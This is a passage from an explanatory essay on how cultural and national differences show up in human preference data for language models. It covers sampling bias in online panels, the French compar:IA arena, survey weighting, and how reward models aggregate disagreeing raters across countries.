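Raters can also prefer an answer because it is more accurate about their culture. These preferences mostly reflect what raters know rather than what they value. If a Chinese rater marks down an answer for misquoting a proverb, a Japanese rater who knew the proverb would do the same.

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected native speakers' judgements of answers to 3,490 questions in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. The questions cover specific entities, social norms, everyday knowledge, language and opinions on cultural subjects. The speakers ranked answers from nine models by how culturally appropriate they were and scored them from 1 to 10. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese people did the main ranking and scoring, and a few others rated the answers to 75 questions each as a check.

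Raters agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese. Agreement was probably higher because the models ranged from small ones to some of the strongest of 2024, and people readily agree that a fluent, correct answer is better than a confused one. Opinion questions make up only one of the five categories, so high overall agreement is weak evidence that speakers of a language share the same values.

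Only one additional person took part in the check for Arabic. Three people can establish that an answer gets a greeting or a holiday wrong, but they can't represent the preferences of Arabic speakers across more than 20 countries. Guo and colleagues recruited international students to write many of the questions about norms and everyday life, because moving abroad had made them notice things that people at home take for granted. This is a sensible way to find good questions, but it would be a poor way to find typical preferences.

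CARE also cannot show whether preferences differ by language, because each language has its own questions. Wu and Piper used the same stories for every language but paired each language with one country, so a difference between Korean and Portuguese readers could come from language or country. Separating the two would require, for instance, Spanish speakers in Spain and Mexico to judge the same Spanish answers. HUMAINE comes close, with one language and two countries, but it does not compare the countries directly.

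Factual knowledge can be mistaken for values in other studies too. One dilemma in PLURAL's test was about organising a family reunion. One of the two comparison models suggested a recurring date, while the model tuned on survey data suggested a WhatsApp group, which a participant called "quintessentially Indian". Family is equally important in both answers. The WhatsApp suggestion fits how many Indian families keep in touch, and a developer could get a model to make it by giving the model better information about India, without changing its values.

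### Where country matters and where other traits matter more

Results from quite different studies can be compared using the variance formula. The table shows its results for the personal choices in the study by Borah and colleagues, the five-country survey behind Community Alignment, and the final opinions in Meta's 2023 forum. All groups in a row are treated as equally large.

| What people chose or supported | Groups | Range | Share of variance between groups |
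|---|---|---|---|
| A personal wish over a custom | five countries | 23–42% | 3% |
| A model's default answer over three varied ones | five countries | 35–61% | 3% |
| Using people's online activity to personalise replies | four countries | 32–65% | 7% |
| Chatbots that are inoffensive by default | four countries | 66–73% | 0.4% |
| Offensive replies in certain cases | German men and women | 35–60% | 6% |

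The second row comes closest to the definition of a country difference. The prompts and candidate answers were the same apart from translation, and with 3,000 people in each country, the gap between Americans and Indians can't be due to chance. But each sample matched its own country's population, so the samples differed in age and schooling. The gap is also weak evidence of a difference in values, since the survey's two value dimensions did not distinguish the countries once the researchers set aside the default.

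Country mattered most for the use of personal data, where a single global default would go against the majority in either Brazil or Germany. That question was about a rule, and people might not notice the difference in any one answer. On offensive language, the four countries were close together but German men and women were far apart, so a developer would learn more from a rater's gender than from their nationality. Previous chatbot use can matter as much. The 20- to 30-point gap between American users and non-users on letting people use chatbots as they like corresponds to roughly 4–9% of the variance.

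Evidence is most limited on the contested moral and political subjects where people would most expect countries to differ. Community Alignment's prepared prompts left out most of these subjects, and PRISM's raters rarely asked matching questions about them. OpenAI's 2025 study used contested prompts, but too few people judged each one to detect even a ten-point gap between two countries, which would take more than 40 times as many people.

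## What online samples can show about a culture

Suppose 300 Brazilians from an online panel compare two answers, and 60% prefer answer A. This shows that Brazilian culture favours A only if several assumptions hold. Panel members have to resemble other Brazilian adults. Those who meet the study's entry requirements, such as speaking fluent English or owning a laptop, have to resemble the rest of the panel. The group has to be large enough that chance matters little, and the preferences of a country's residents have to be a fair measure of its culture.

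Recruiting more people makes chance matter less, but it does nothing about who can take part. If a study excludes some adults, its error from that alone is

error = share of adults excluded × (average of those included − average of those excluded)

If only 10% of adults could have taken part, and 60% of them prefer A compared with 45% of everyone else, the study overstates support for A by 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 points. True support is 46.5%, so the study would wrongly show that most adults prefer A. Increasing the sample from 300 raters to 300,000 would not correct this error.

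### Who is on the panel

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a survey about the hidden instructions that developers give chatbots, shows who tends to join a Prolific study when it is open to many countries. Participants had to speak fluent English and have used a chatbot before. The 109 participants came from 19 countries, but 61 of them were in the United Kingdom or the United States. Thirteen countries had between one and three participants each. Most participants had a university-level qualification.

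Researchers often have to settle for countries where an online panel can supply participants. Tahaei and colleagues ran a pilot survey on Prolific with one country per continent, chosen partly by where they could find participants. Israel represented Asia, Chile represented South America and South Africa represented Africa. They admit that a title promising results "across six continents" would have attracted readers and misled them. PLURAL could not recruit enough raters in Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

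YouGov's panels are large enough to fill quotas in Brazil and India, as the five-country survey behind Community Alignment showed. But the Indian panel seems unusual even after matching on age, gender, education and region. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that half of the Indian participants chose to read the prompts in English rather than Hindi, while only about one in ten people reported speaking English in India's 2011 census. Some participants may have chosen English because their own language, such as Tamil or Bengali, was not offered, but they still had to know English well enough to choose between four answers.

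*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) reports that the World Values Survey used stratified random sampling in 66 countries. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a common description of the people psychologists usually study.) In stratified random sampling, researchers divide a country into parts, such as regions, and select people at random within each. They can select someone who has never heard of an online panel, although that person may refuse to take part.

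The World Values Survey can't replace preference data, but researchers could use it as an inexpensive check on them. They could ask their own raters a few of its questions, such as how important God is in their lives, and compare the answers with those of the survey's random sample from the same country. A large gap would be a clear warning that the raters' values aren't typical of the country, but a close match would be only mildly reassuring, because people with similar values may still prefer different model answers.

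Even surveys described as nationally representative can be unreliable about minorities. Tahaei and colleagues cite two British surveys that put smoking among Bangladeshi women at 1% and 6% but did not differ in this way about the white majority. They also reviewed 44 papers on public attitudes to AI, of which 14 claimed a representative sample and ten did not say where they had found their participants.

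### Language, schooling and devices

Entry requirements narrow the pool further. PRISM's task did not work on phones, and Community Alignment required all its raters to know some English. The company that hired them could usually invite people who matched the targets for each country, but many of those it invited never completed the work.

The result is clearest in schooling. Of the Brazilian raters, 74% had completed a post-secondary course or gone on to graduate study, and 17% had no more than secondary schooling. Brazilian adults as a whole have far less schooling. The targets were set to match users of generative AI, who probably have more schooling than other Brazilians, but the researchers still found education the hardest trait to balance. They think the English requirement made it harder, outside the United States, to recruit people with less schooling.

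Sampling people who work online in English probably makes countries look more alike than they are, since a Brazilian and an Indian who both work this way are likely to have more in common than a randomly chosen Brazilian and Indian. This is a guess, and the effect could be the reverse on some topics. For example, educated Indians and Brazilians may disagree with each other about caste or race more than other Indians and Brazilians do, because they have read more about it.

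### AI-written and dishonest answers

A sample can also contain answers that do not come from the person who was paid for them. Tahaei and colleagues collected 300 responses in July and August 2023 and discarded 18. Six came from people who had failed attention checks. The other 12, or 4% of the total, contained text that the researchers judged to be AI-generated or copied from the internet. They decided this by discussion, so the true number could be higher or lower. Models write much more convincingly now than they did in 2023, so the same judgement would be harder to make.

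Kirk and colleagues discouraged PRISM's participants from using a language model to write their responses, and Community Alignment's managers removed raters who pasted in explanations or seemed to have written them with AI tools. But a rater can ask a chatbot which of four answers is best and click on that one, leaving no text to inspect.

If raters in every country delegate their choices to similar models, countries will look more alike than they are. When 30% of raters in two countries do this, a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. If delegating is more common in one country, the two can instead look more different than they are. For example, half of the raters who choose for themselves in each country might prefer answer A, while the chatbot always picks A. If 4% of raters delegate in the first country and 30% in the second, A gets 52% in the first and 65% in the second, a 13-point gap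 even though the two populations have the same preferences.

### Sixteen people per country

Even a perfectly random sample tells us little about a country if it contains only a few people. Suppose a poll divides 1,040 people evenly among 64 countries, which is roughly how thinly a round of Global Dialogues is spread. Each country gets about 16 people. For a share near one half, the 95% margin of error is

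1.96 × √(0.25 / 16) ≈ 0.245

or about 25 points in either direction. If eight of the 16 people prefer answer A, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The margin for the gap between two such countries is about 35 points, so the poll would miss nearly every difference between countries that studies of preferences have found. Reducing each country's margin to five points would take 384 people per country, or about 24,600 in total.

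If the 1,040 people were a random sample of the 64 countries' combined population, the margin of error would be only about three percentage points. A poll can therefore be large enough to support an overall figure but far too small to support estimates for each country.

*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) describes its 5,629 respondents in 13 countries as nationally representative. The researchers aimed for at least 300 people per country but recruited only 56 in Cameroon, which gives a margin of 13 points from sampling error alone. They attribute the shortfall to recruiting constraints and Cameroon's smaller population. The constraints are a better explanation, because a country with millions of adults has more than enough people for a sample of 300 if recruiters can reach them.

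### Countries and cultures

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and established that 60% of Indian adults prefer answer A, it would be an odd use of the word "culture" to say that Indian culture prefers A when the other 40% do not. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* makes a similar point about the World Values Survey, which it treats as representing a country's mainstream views rather than the full range.

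People within a country also differ in language and customs. In Community Alignment, 26% of the Indian raters belonged to the Dravidian group, whose languages include Tamil and Telugu, but they could take part only in Hindi or English. If their answers differed from those of other Indian raters, the cause might be culture, region or having to judge answers in a second or third language. An average for India would not show the difference, whatever its cause. France and Italy lack suitable official figures on ethnicity, so the researchers balanced those samples on immigration status and nationality, which are much cruder measures.

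Claims about what people prefer are about shares of a population, so naming the group that researchers studied, such as "English-speaking Prolific members in Brazil", is usually more accurate than naming the culture.

### compar:IA, the French government's arena

The French government runs compar:IA, a public website that has collected far more judgements than researchers have collected from paid panels. Its operators know almost nothing about the people who made those judgements, while researchers who use paid panels at least know their raters' ages and countries. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) explains how the website works. A visitor types any request, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, react to individual messages or vote for the better model. The website then names the models and estimates the energy they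 used.

People can use compar:IA without an account, and they are not paid. Between its launch in October 2024 and 7 February 2026, it collected over 600,000 prompts and more than 250,000 votes, with 104 models available by then. About 89% of the prompts were in French, compared with only 1.5% of the conversations in an earlier public dataset from Chatbot Arena, so compar:IA supplies French data that the earlier dataset mostly lacked.

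The operators do not ask visitors about their age, occupation, education or place of residence. Researchers can see that a vote followed a conversation in French, but it could have come from Belgium, Quebec or Senegal. Termignon and colleagues say that users tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools, and that publicity through schools and public institutions reinforces this. Science and education account for 32% of the topic labels on prompts. Professional use is probably underrepresented, because people hesitate to enter confidential work on a site that may publish it. The publicity may also lead people to ask more questions about French language and culture than they would in daily life.

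Termignon and colleagues argue that because voters are unpaid, their votes better reflect spontaneous public engagement. This is a fair contrast with hired raters, but school use complicates it. The team expected more than 1.5 million students to use compar:IA in 2026 through PIX, a national platform for teaching and certifying digital skills. If one in ten cast a single vote, classroom exercises would add 150,000 votes, more than half the number the site collected in its first 16 months. The average could then shift simply because a teaching programme had grown.

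### What 250,000 votes are worth

With a random sample of 250,000 people, the margin of error would be 0.2 points. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity in 2018 that shows how misleading such a figure can be when people decide for themselves whether to take part:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the population size, n is the number of people who took part, σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, and ρ is the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion.

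The identity holds however people came to take part. Each person is given a score of 1 if they took part and 0 if they did not. The difference between the participants' average opinion and everyone's average is the covariance between this score and opinion, divided by the share who took part, n/N. That covariance is the correlation between the score and opinion multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the score is √((n/N)(1 − n/N)). Substituting these gives the formula.

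As an example, take the opinion that an answer is better with its key phrases in bold, and suppose half of all adults hold it, so that σ is 0.5. Treat compar:IA's 250,000 votes as coming from separate people among 50 million adults. The square root is then √199, or about 14.1. Nobody has measured ρ for compar:IA, so the value has to be assumed. With a correlation of 0.005, the error is

0.005 × 14.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.035

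or 3.5 points, about 18 times the margin that a random sample of the same size would have. A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m. Setting this equal to Meng's error gives m = 1 / (199 × 0.005²), or about 200. On this assumption, the 250,000 votes are as informative about the population's average as 200 people chosen at random.

A correlation of 0.005 sounds negligible, but it is easier to judge as a difference in how often people take part:

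| Assumed correlation | Participants per 10,000 adults who prefer bold | Participants per 10,000 adults who don't | Error | Random sample of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.7 points | about 5,000 people |
| 0.005 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 3.5 points | about 200 people |
| 0.01 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 7.1 points | about 50 people |

In the middle row, people who like bold text are about 15% more likely to vote than people who don't. A difference of that size could easily arise if, say, students like bold text more than pensioners do and also use compar:IA more. If the 15% difference persisted, doubling the number of participants from the same sources would leave the error at 3.5 points.

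The assumed value is plausible for at least some questions. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part in a large survey before the 2016 American election and supporting Donald Trump. On other questions, compar:IA's correlation could be close to zero or much larger, and its sign may differ. The calculation also overstates the sample's value in one respect, because one person can vote many times. The published data have no user identifiers, so researchers cannot tell how many people cast the votes.

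### Whether French votes show French taste

A vote on compar:IA may also be about something other than culture. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined how formatting, length and wording go with winning. Zilinskas works on compar:IA. Their data, released in July 2026, contained 137,293 conversations in French in which the user picked a winner. (At a correlation of 0.005, that many votes would be worth about 110 random respondents.)

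They added the features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β(A) − β(B) + Σ γ·Δ]))

Each β is the strength of a model. Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as the amount of bold text, measured in standard deviations. Each γ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning, after the formula accounts for the models and the other features. The last column of the table converts the results into the chance of winning a contest that would otherwise be even.

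| One standard deviation more of... | Change in the odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

Longer answers tend to have more bold text and more lists, so the separate figures for these features are uncertain. The figures for bold text and varied vocabulary changed least across versions of the analysis. Zilinskas and colleagues measured how varied the vocabulary was within stretches of 50 words, because longer texts repeat more words.

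The individual effects are small, but they add up over thousands of votes. After adjustment for all the features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. Three models from the French company Mistral came second, third and ninth in the raw ranking, but fell to 15th, 24th and 33rd when Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting alone. Their high positions seem to result in large part from heavy formatting, which is not particularly French, so the raw ranking alone does not show that French people prefer French models, for example because of their command of the language.

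The adjusted ranking is not necessarily the right one, because good answers are often well organised and removing the effect of headings may remove some of the credit for that. If adjustment removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of ability that involve no voting. On seven such tests, agreement was slightly lower after adjusting for formatting, though none of the differences was statistically clear. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which seems sensible. They also recommend an experiment that shows the same text with and without formatting, since their data can show only that formatting and winning are correlated.

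When people voted after a single exchange, as they did for about 89% of the votes, a response with one standard deviation more bold text had 15.8% higher odds of winning. When they voted after a longer conversation, the increase was 3.1%. People who continue a conversation may differ from those who don't, or they may have more information by the time they vote. Either way, a site that attracted more long conversations could produce a different ranking from the same population.

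LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, offers another check, because its users write mostly in English. Zilinskas and colleagues compared how compar:IA and LMArena rank models, using a measure that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The raw compar:IA ranking scored 0.79 against LMArena's overall ranking and 0.78 against its ranking for French conversations. If French speakers had distinctive tastes in models, the second figure should be higher. The comparison is rough, because it covers 49 models in one case and 40 in the other, and people who visit such sites may resemble one another whatever language they speak. Still, it doesn't support the idea of a distinctively French ranking.

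The French team has been adapting compar:IA to other languages since November 2025, starting with Danish, and aims for tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each. By February 2026, it had 1,240 prompts in Danish. Using the same website everywhere will make the data easier to compare, but the users may still differ between countries. If French votes come largely from classrooms and Danish ones from technology enthusiasts, a gap between the two rankings could reflect that difference rather than a cultural one.

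### Quotas, weights and models

Quotas are one of three common ways to bring a sample closer to its population, but they help only as far as they match it, and some researchers set them for other reasons. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* aimed for equal numbers of men and women and of people in each of five age bands. People over 55 would be a fifth of the sample in every country, although they are about half of all adults in Japan and a much smaller share in Nigeria. Equal bands are useful for comparing age groups, but an unweighted average over them does not represent the adult population of any of the 13 countries.

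Kirk and colleagues write that 300 people was the minimum for a "statistical guarantee of representativeness" in PRISM's British and American samples. That guarantee could hold only for the traits they matched, and recruiting more panel members would not extend it to other traits.

Weighting changes how much each person counts after the survey. Suppose 80% of a sample of 300 have a degree, compared with 20% of the population, and that 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates prefer answer A. The raw result is 56%. Counting each graduate as a quarter of a person and each non-graduate as four people gives 44%, which reverses the result. This comes at a cost in precision, because the estimate now depends mainly on the 60 non-graduates. The usual formula for the equivalent number of equally weighted people is

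(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 300² / 975 ≈ 92

so the margin of error grows from about 6 points to about 10.

Studies usually weight on several traits at once. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including China. It recruited at least 2,000 people in each country from the online panels of the company Dynata, which then used rim weighting on age, gender and education. This procedure adjusts the weights to match the population on age, then gender, then education. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier ones, so the cycle repeats until all three traits match. Rim weighting matches each trait separately but not every combination, so the sample could have the right numbers of older people and non-graduates but too few older non-graduates.

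Multilevel regression with poststratification deals with combinations, and with groups too small to stand alone. First, a regression predicts opinion from traits such as age, education and region. In a multilevel regression, the prediction for a small group lies between the group's own average and what the model expects from other groups. In the simplest case,

estimate = w × group's average + (1 − w) × overall average, with w = n / (n + k)

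where k is the variance of opinion within groups divided by the variance between them. The researchers then multiply the prediction for each type of person by that type's share of the population, according to a census, and add up the results.

Suppose 70% of a country's 16 raters prefer answer A, in a study where the average across countries is 50%. If the countries' true figures typically differ from that average by about 10 points, k is 0.25/0.01 = 25 and w, the weight on the country's own result, is 16/41, or 0.39. The estimate is then 58%. This is usually a better guess than 70%, because a result that high from 16 people is likely to be partly luck. But more than 60% of the weight is on other countries' answers, so the method will tend to make a country with few raters look close to average, even if its people's preferences are unusual.

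All these methods assume that participants of a given type have the same preferences as non-participants of that type. In the weighting example, the 60 non-graduates represent four-fifths of the population. If they joined the panel because they spend their days online, they may not be typical of non-graduates. Suppose that only 25% of non-graduates in the population prefer A, instead of the sample's 40%. The true figure is then 32%, and the weighted estimate of 44% is still 12 points too high. Weighting also cannot represent a type of person who is missing from the sample, or recover a rater's own preference when a chatbot made the choice.

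The methods also require information about who the raters are. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that the methods can't be used on compar:IA's data, which lack this information. The team may later invite users to answer a few optional questions about themselves, such as how familiar they are with AI. This would help, though the people who answered might differ from those who didn't.

### Claims that online samples can support

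A biased sample can still refute a claim that everyone wants the same thing. Suppose a study accurately describes the preferences of a tenth of a country's adults, and 40% of them reject answer A. Then at least 4% of all adults reject it, whatever the rest think. In India, that would be tens of millions of people. This minimum may be enough for a developer deciding whether one default answer will suit everybody. But the study shows little about the majority, since support for A among all adults could be anywhere from 6% to 96%.

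Online samples are also suitable for experiments. For example, compar:IA could show a randomly chosen half of its visitors a pair of answers with bold text in one of them, and show the other half the same pair in plain text. Random assignment would make the two halves alike, even if neither resembled the French population, so any difference in votes beyond chance would be an effect of the bold text. The effect might differ in size among other people, but researchers could cheaply repeat the experiment on panels in several countries. An effect that appeared in all of them would be less likely to depend on something peculiar to one panel.

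The right population to sample is sometimes the users of generative AI rather than the whole country. Community Alignment aimed to match those users, and a developer may reasonably care most about the people who will use its model. Panel members, who are online and mostly well educated, probably resemble those users more than they resemble all adults. This argument is weaker for public rules that also affect people who never use a chatbot, and for a company that hopes to reach people its current products do not suit.

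No one has collected a perfect random sample of preferences between model answers, so it is fairer to compare online samples with earlier datasets. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on data from about forty contractors, chosen partly because they agreed with its own researchers. PRISM's 1,500 raters gave their own opinions and described themselves in enough detail for others to find the gaps in the sample. compar:IA's users did not describe themselves, but they asked hundreds of thousands of their own questions in French. Developers improving a model's French have good reason to use those data, as long as they do not present the result as the preferences of the French public.

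## How countries are weighted when their preferences are pooled

A developer with preference data from several countries usually trains a single reward model on all of them. Training minimises an error averaged over the recorded comparisons, so by default each country's weight is its share of the comparisons. That share can result from which countries have large online panels, or from how many conversations each person completes, without anyone choosing it. A developer who wants different weights can multiply the error on each comparison by a number that depends on the rater's country.

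### Four rules for the same votes

Suppose 330 of 1,000 raters live in the United States, roughly the American share in OpenAI's 2025 study. Of these Americans, 70% prefer answer A, compared with 42% of raters in every other country. A gets 231 American votes and about 281 others, and wins with 51%. But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. With that weight, A gets

0.04 × 70% + 0.96 × 42% ≈ 43%

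and loses, although no rater has changed their mind. The table adds two more rules, assuming that the raters come from 20 countries and that Americans are 15% of the model's users.

| Weight countries by | American weight | Support for A |
|---|---|---|
| Raters recruited | 33% | 51% |
| Equal shares | 5% | 43% |
| Population | 4% | 43% |
| Users | 15% | 46% |

A wins only if the American weight is above about 29%.

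Weighting countries by the number of raters recruited in each makes sense if raters are interchangeable, so that each judgement is a noisy measurement of the same underlying quality. This assumption is more reasonable for answers about recipes than for answers about abortion. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary reward modelling implicitly relies on it. The article surveys work that applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, to language models.

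Giving every country equal weight stops large countries from swamping small ones, but it makes one Icelander count for as much as several thousand Indians. Weighting by population counts people equally, including those who never use a chatbot, and gives India and China together over a third of the total weight. Weighting by number of users favours the people a model serves most directly, but leaves out those it affects in other ways, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer's chatbot rejects. It can also reinforce itself, because a model that suits its current users will attract more people like them.

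India supplied 33% of the raters in the Community Alignment dataset. Its share would be 20% if all countries were weighted equally and about 68% if they were weighted by population. Weighting by population would also reduce the combined share of France and Italy from 29% to 6%.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from everyone an AI system will affect, which is closer to weighting countries by population than by number of users. They also discuss anonymity, the requirement that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Country weights break this rule among raters, because an American's vote and an Indian's vote no longer count equally. But population weights can bring the result closer to anonymity among the people the raters are supposed to represent, who have a stronger claim to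 equal treatment than the raters do.

Weighting cannot represent a country that has no raters, such as India in PRISM. If a country has only a few raters, a large weight makes their individual tastes count as the whole country's preferences.

### What one reward model learns from two countries

Suppose 80% of people in one country prefer answer A to answer B, and 80% in another prefer B to A. A reward model fitted to both countries with equal weight gives the two answers the same score, as it would if the majorities were 55%. Yet most people in each country may think one answer is clearly better.

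Equal scores also don't make the tuned model neutral. They leave the relative frequency of the two answers unchanged, so a model that wrote A nine times as often as B before tuning will still do so afterward.

A small lead can have a large effect. In the earlier example, A's 51% gives it a lead of only 0.05 in score. If a model that wrote A and B equally often is tuned to maximise the penalised reward, it will choose A over B 62% of the time when β, the strength of the penalty for change, is 0.1, and 99% of the time when β is 0.01. With population weights and β at 0.1, it will choose A only 6% of the time. Halpern and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" when a model's answers narrow towards a few favourites.

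With more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by a voting method called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern and colleagues prove this for an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. Once training has minimized the error, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its true average win rate. A higher score from the model always means a higher predicted win rate, so the model's scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores.

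For example, a couple asks whether to live together before marriage. Answer A advises them to respect their families' wishes, B tells them to do as they like, and C lists considerations on both sides. Everyone in the first country, which has 60% of the weight, ranks the answers A, C, B. Everyone in the second country ranks them B, C, A. A fourth answer is then added, a clumsier copy of C that everyone ranks just below C.

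| Answer | Borda score with three answers | Borda score with the copy added |
|---|---|---|
| A: respect your families | 60% | 60% |
| B: please yourselves | 40% | 40% |
| C: considerations on both sides | 50% | 67% |
| Copy of C | not included | 33% |

The copy makes C the winner, although 60% still prefer A to C and C is nobody's first choice. C may be a good compromise, since both countries rank it second, but it wins because a model happened to write it twice. Conitzer and colleagues note that near-identical answers may be quite common when the candidates come from a chatbot. Halpern and colleagues describe a more general criticism of the Borda count, which is that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

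*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), one of the papers that connected the Borda count with reward models, points out that this voting rule gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, if raters in the first country claimed to prefer the clumsy copy to the original, C's score would fall to 47% and A would win.

In practice, a reward model scores every answer with one shared set of parameters, so fitting some comparisons better can mean fitting others worse. The result can be worse than a compromise. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank answer B above answer A even when every rater prefers A. The proof doesn't show that this happens often, but it means that countries may not get the result they want even when they all agree.

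### Other ways to handle disagreement

Many developers instead take a majority vote on each pair of answers and train on the winners. The main objection is that a 51% majority then counts the same as a 99% one, so a country that is regularly outvoted may have no influence at all. CoVal-core has a related problem because it tilts towards its participants' dominant views. Defenders can reply that voting filters out careless mistakes, which is an advantage on questions of fact.

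On questions of value, majority votes may not produce a consistent ranking. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Three established voting methods each pick a different winner from these ballots. The developer therefore has to choose a voting method as well as the countries' weights.

Another approach keeps the disagreement in the trained system. *Distributional Preference Learning* estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, which can show that raters disagree. Other researchers train several reward models and let the language model draw on all of them, so in the example it might write A 60% of the time and B 40%. The objection is that two couples with the same question could get opposite advice by chance. Conitzer and colleagues reply that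 always giving the same answer to a controversial question leaves out relevant considerations, and suggest that a model could list several typical answers in one response.

Choosing among answers at random does not always protect a minority. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model whose answers should win at least half of the comparisons against any rival model's answers. If majority preferences form a cycle, the model mixes several answers. But if one answer beats all the others, as A does in the example, the method in its pure form always gives that answer. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how people choose, no other method that uses only anonymous pairwise choices has a better worst-case guarantee for average satisfaction than Nash learning.

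A developer could instead choose the answer that leaves the least satisfied country as satisfied as possible. One reason to consider this is PRISM's finding that groups of white raters chose models that suited the American sample as a whole but suited people who were not white less well. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. Both answers average 2, but the second leaves half of the people with only 1.

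Choices do not record how satisfied anyone is, so one comparison per person cannot distinguish an evenly split population that is indifferent from one with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues argue that two comparisons per person are enough in some simplified models of choice, and that picking the best of three answers can also work. In Community Alignment, each rater already makes many choices among four answers. A harder problem is that some countries in a dataset like PRISM have only one rater, so a country might appear worst off only because that person was in a bad mood.

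Developers could also give each country its own default. Conitzer and colleagues compare this with a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up so that nobody has to eat somewhere they dislike. They also caution that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals may come into conflict. Another option is to group people by their preferences instead of their nationality, which would also account for differences within countries, such as the gap between German men and women over offensive replies. If each group shrinks to one person, the result is personalisation, which Halpern and colleagues warn could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

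### A test with American and German raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of raters and the treatment of disagreement affect the tuning of real models. They recruited 1,095 Prolific members, 563 living in the United States and 525 in Germany (seven did not say). Each person judged five replies to prompts about gender. An "uncensored" model wrote the replies, sometimes after instructions to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants in Germany saw machine translations that a native speaker had checked.

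Participants rated each reply for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness on a five-point agreement scale, producing 27,375 ratings. The main analysis adjusted for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity together. The table shows every significant difference in that analysis, followed by the result for country.

| Groups compared | Quality | Odds ratio |
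|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxic | 0.82 |
| Men with women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 |
| Conservatives with liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 |
| Black with white participants | Sensitive | 1.58 |
| Black with white participants | Emotionally aware | 1.44 |
| Aged 51–60 with aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 |
| Germany with the United States | All five | 0.86 to 1.08, none significant |

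An odds ratio of 0.82 means that if half of the women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of the men would. Ali and colleagues describe this as men finding replies "18% less toxic", which makes the gap sound larger than it is. They tested 70 differences, so three or four would probably be significant by chance, and the two results for conservatives are the least certain.

The result for country is weaker evidence of agreement between Germany and the United States than it may seem. For toxicity, the figures imply that the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 1.07, so the gap between the two countries could be as large as the gap between men and women. Adjusting for politics and ethnicity may also have removed part of a national difference, especially because "liberal" means different things in the two countries.

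The researchers then used these ratings to tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the tuned models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each as emotionally aware or not. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on Black participants'.

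These results show that the choice of raters affects the tuned model, but they don't show which model people would prefer. GPT-4o-mini may apply a standard of emotional awareness closer to white or liberal raters' own. Black participants might have found the model tuned on their group's ratings more emotionally aware, and asking them would have tested this.

The technical choices had larger effects on toxicity:

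| Choice | Options compared | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
| Disagreement | All ratings or majority vote | 0.084 |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO, tuning for both qualities | 0.139 |

In each row, the first option produced less toxic replies. DPO also raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.029 for GRPO. Ali and colleagues created the two-point scale by converting the five-point answers and dropping the neutral ones, so the comparison does not show how people would have answered on a real two-point scale.

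They interpret the third row as evidence that disagreement contains useful information, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority voting. Keeping only replies on which all raters agreed reduced it least, by 0.039. But keeping every rating also provided about three times as many labels as majority voting. Averaging each reply's ratings, which hides the disagreement and leaves one label per reply, reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all. The problem may therefore be specific to majority voting, which ignores how far the minority's ratings are from the majority's.

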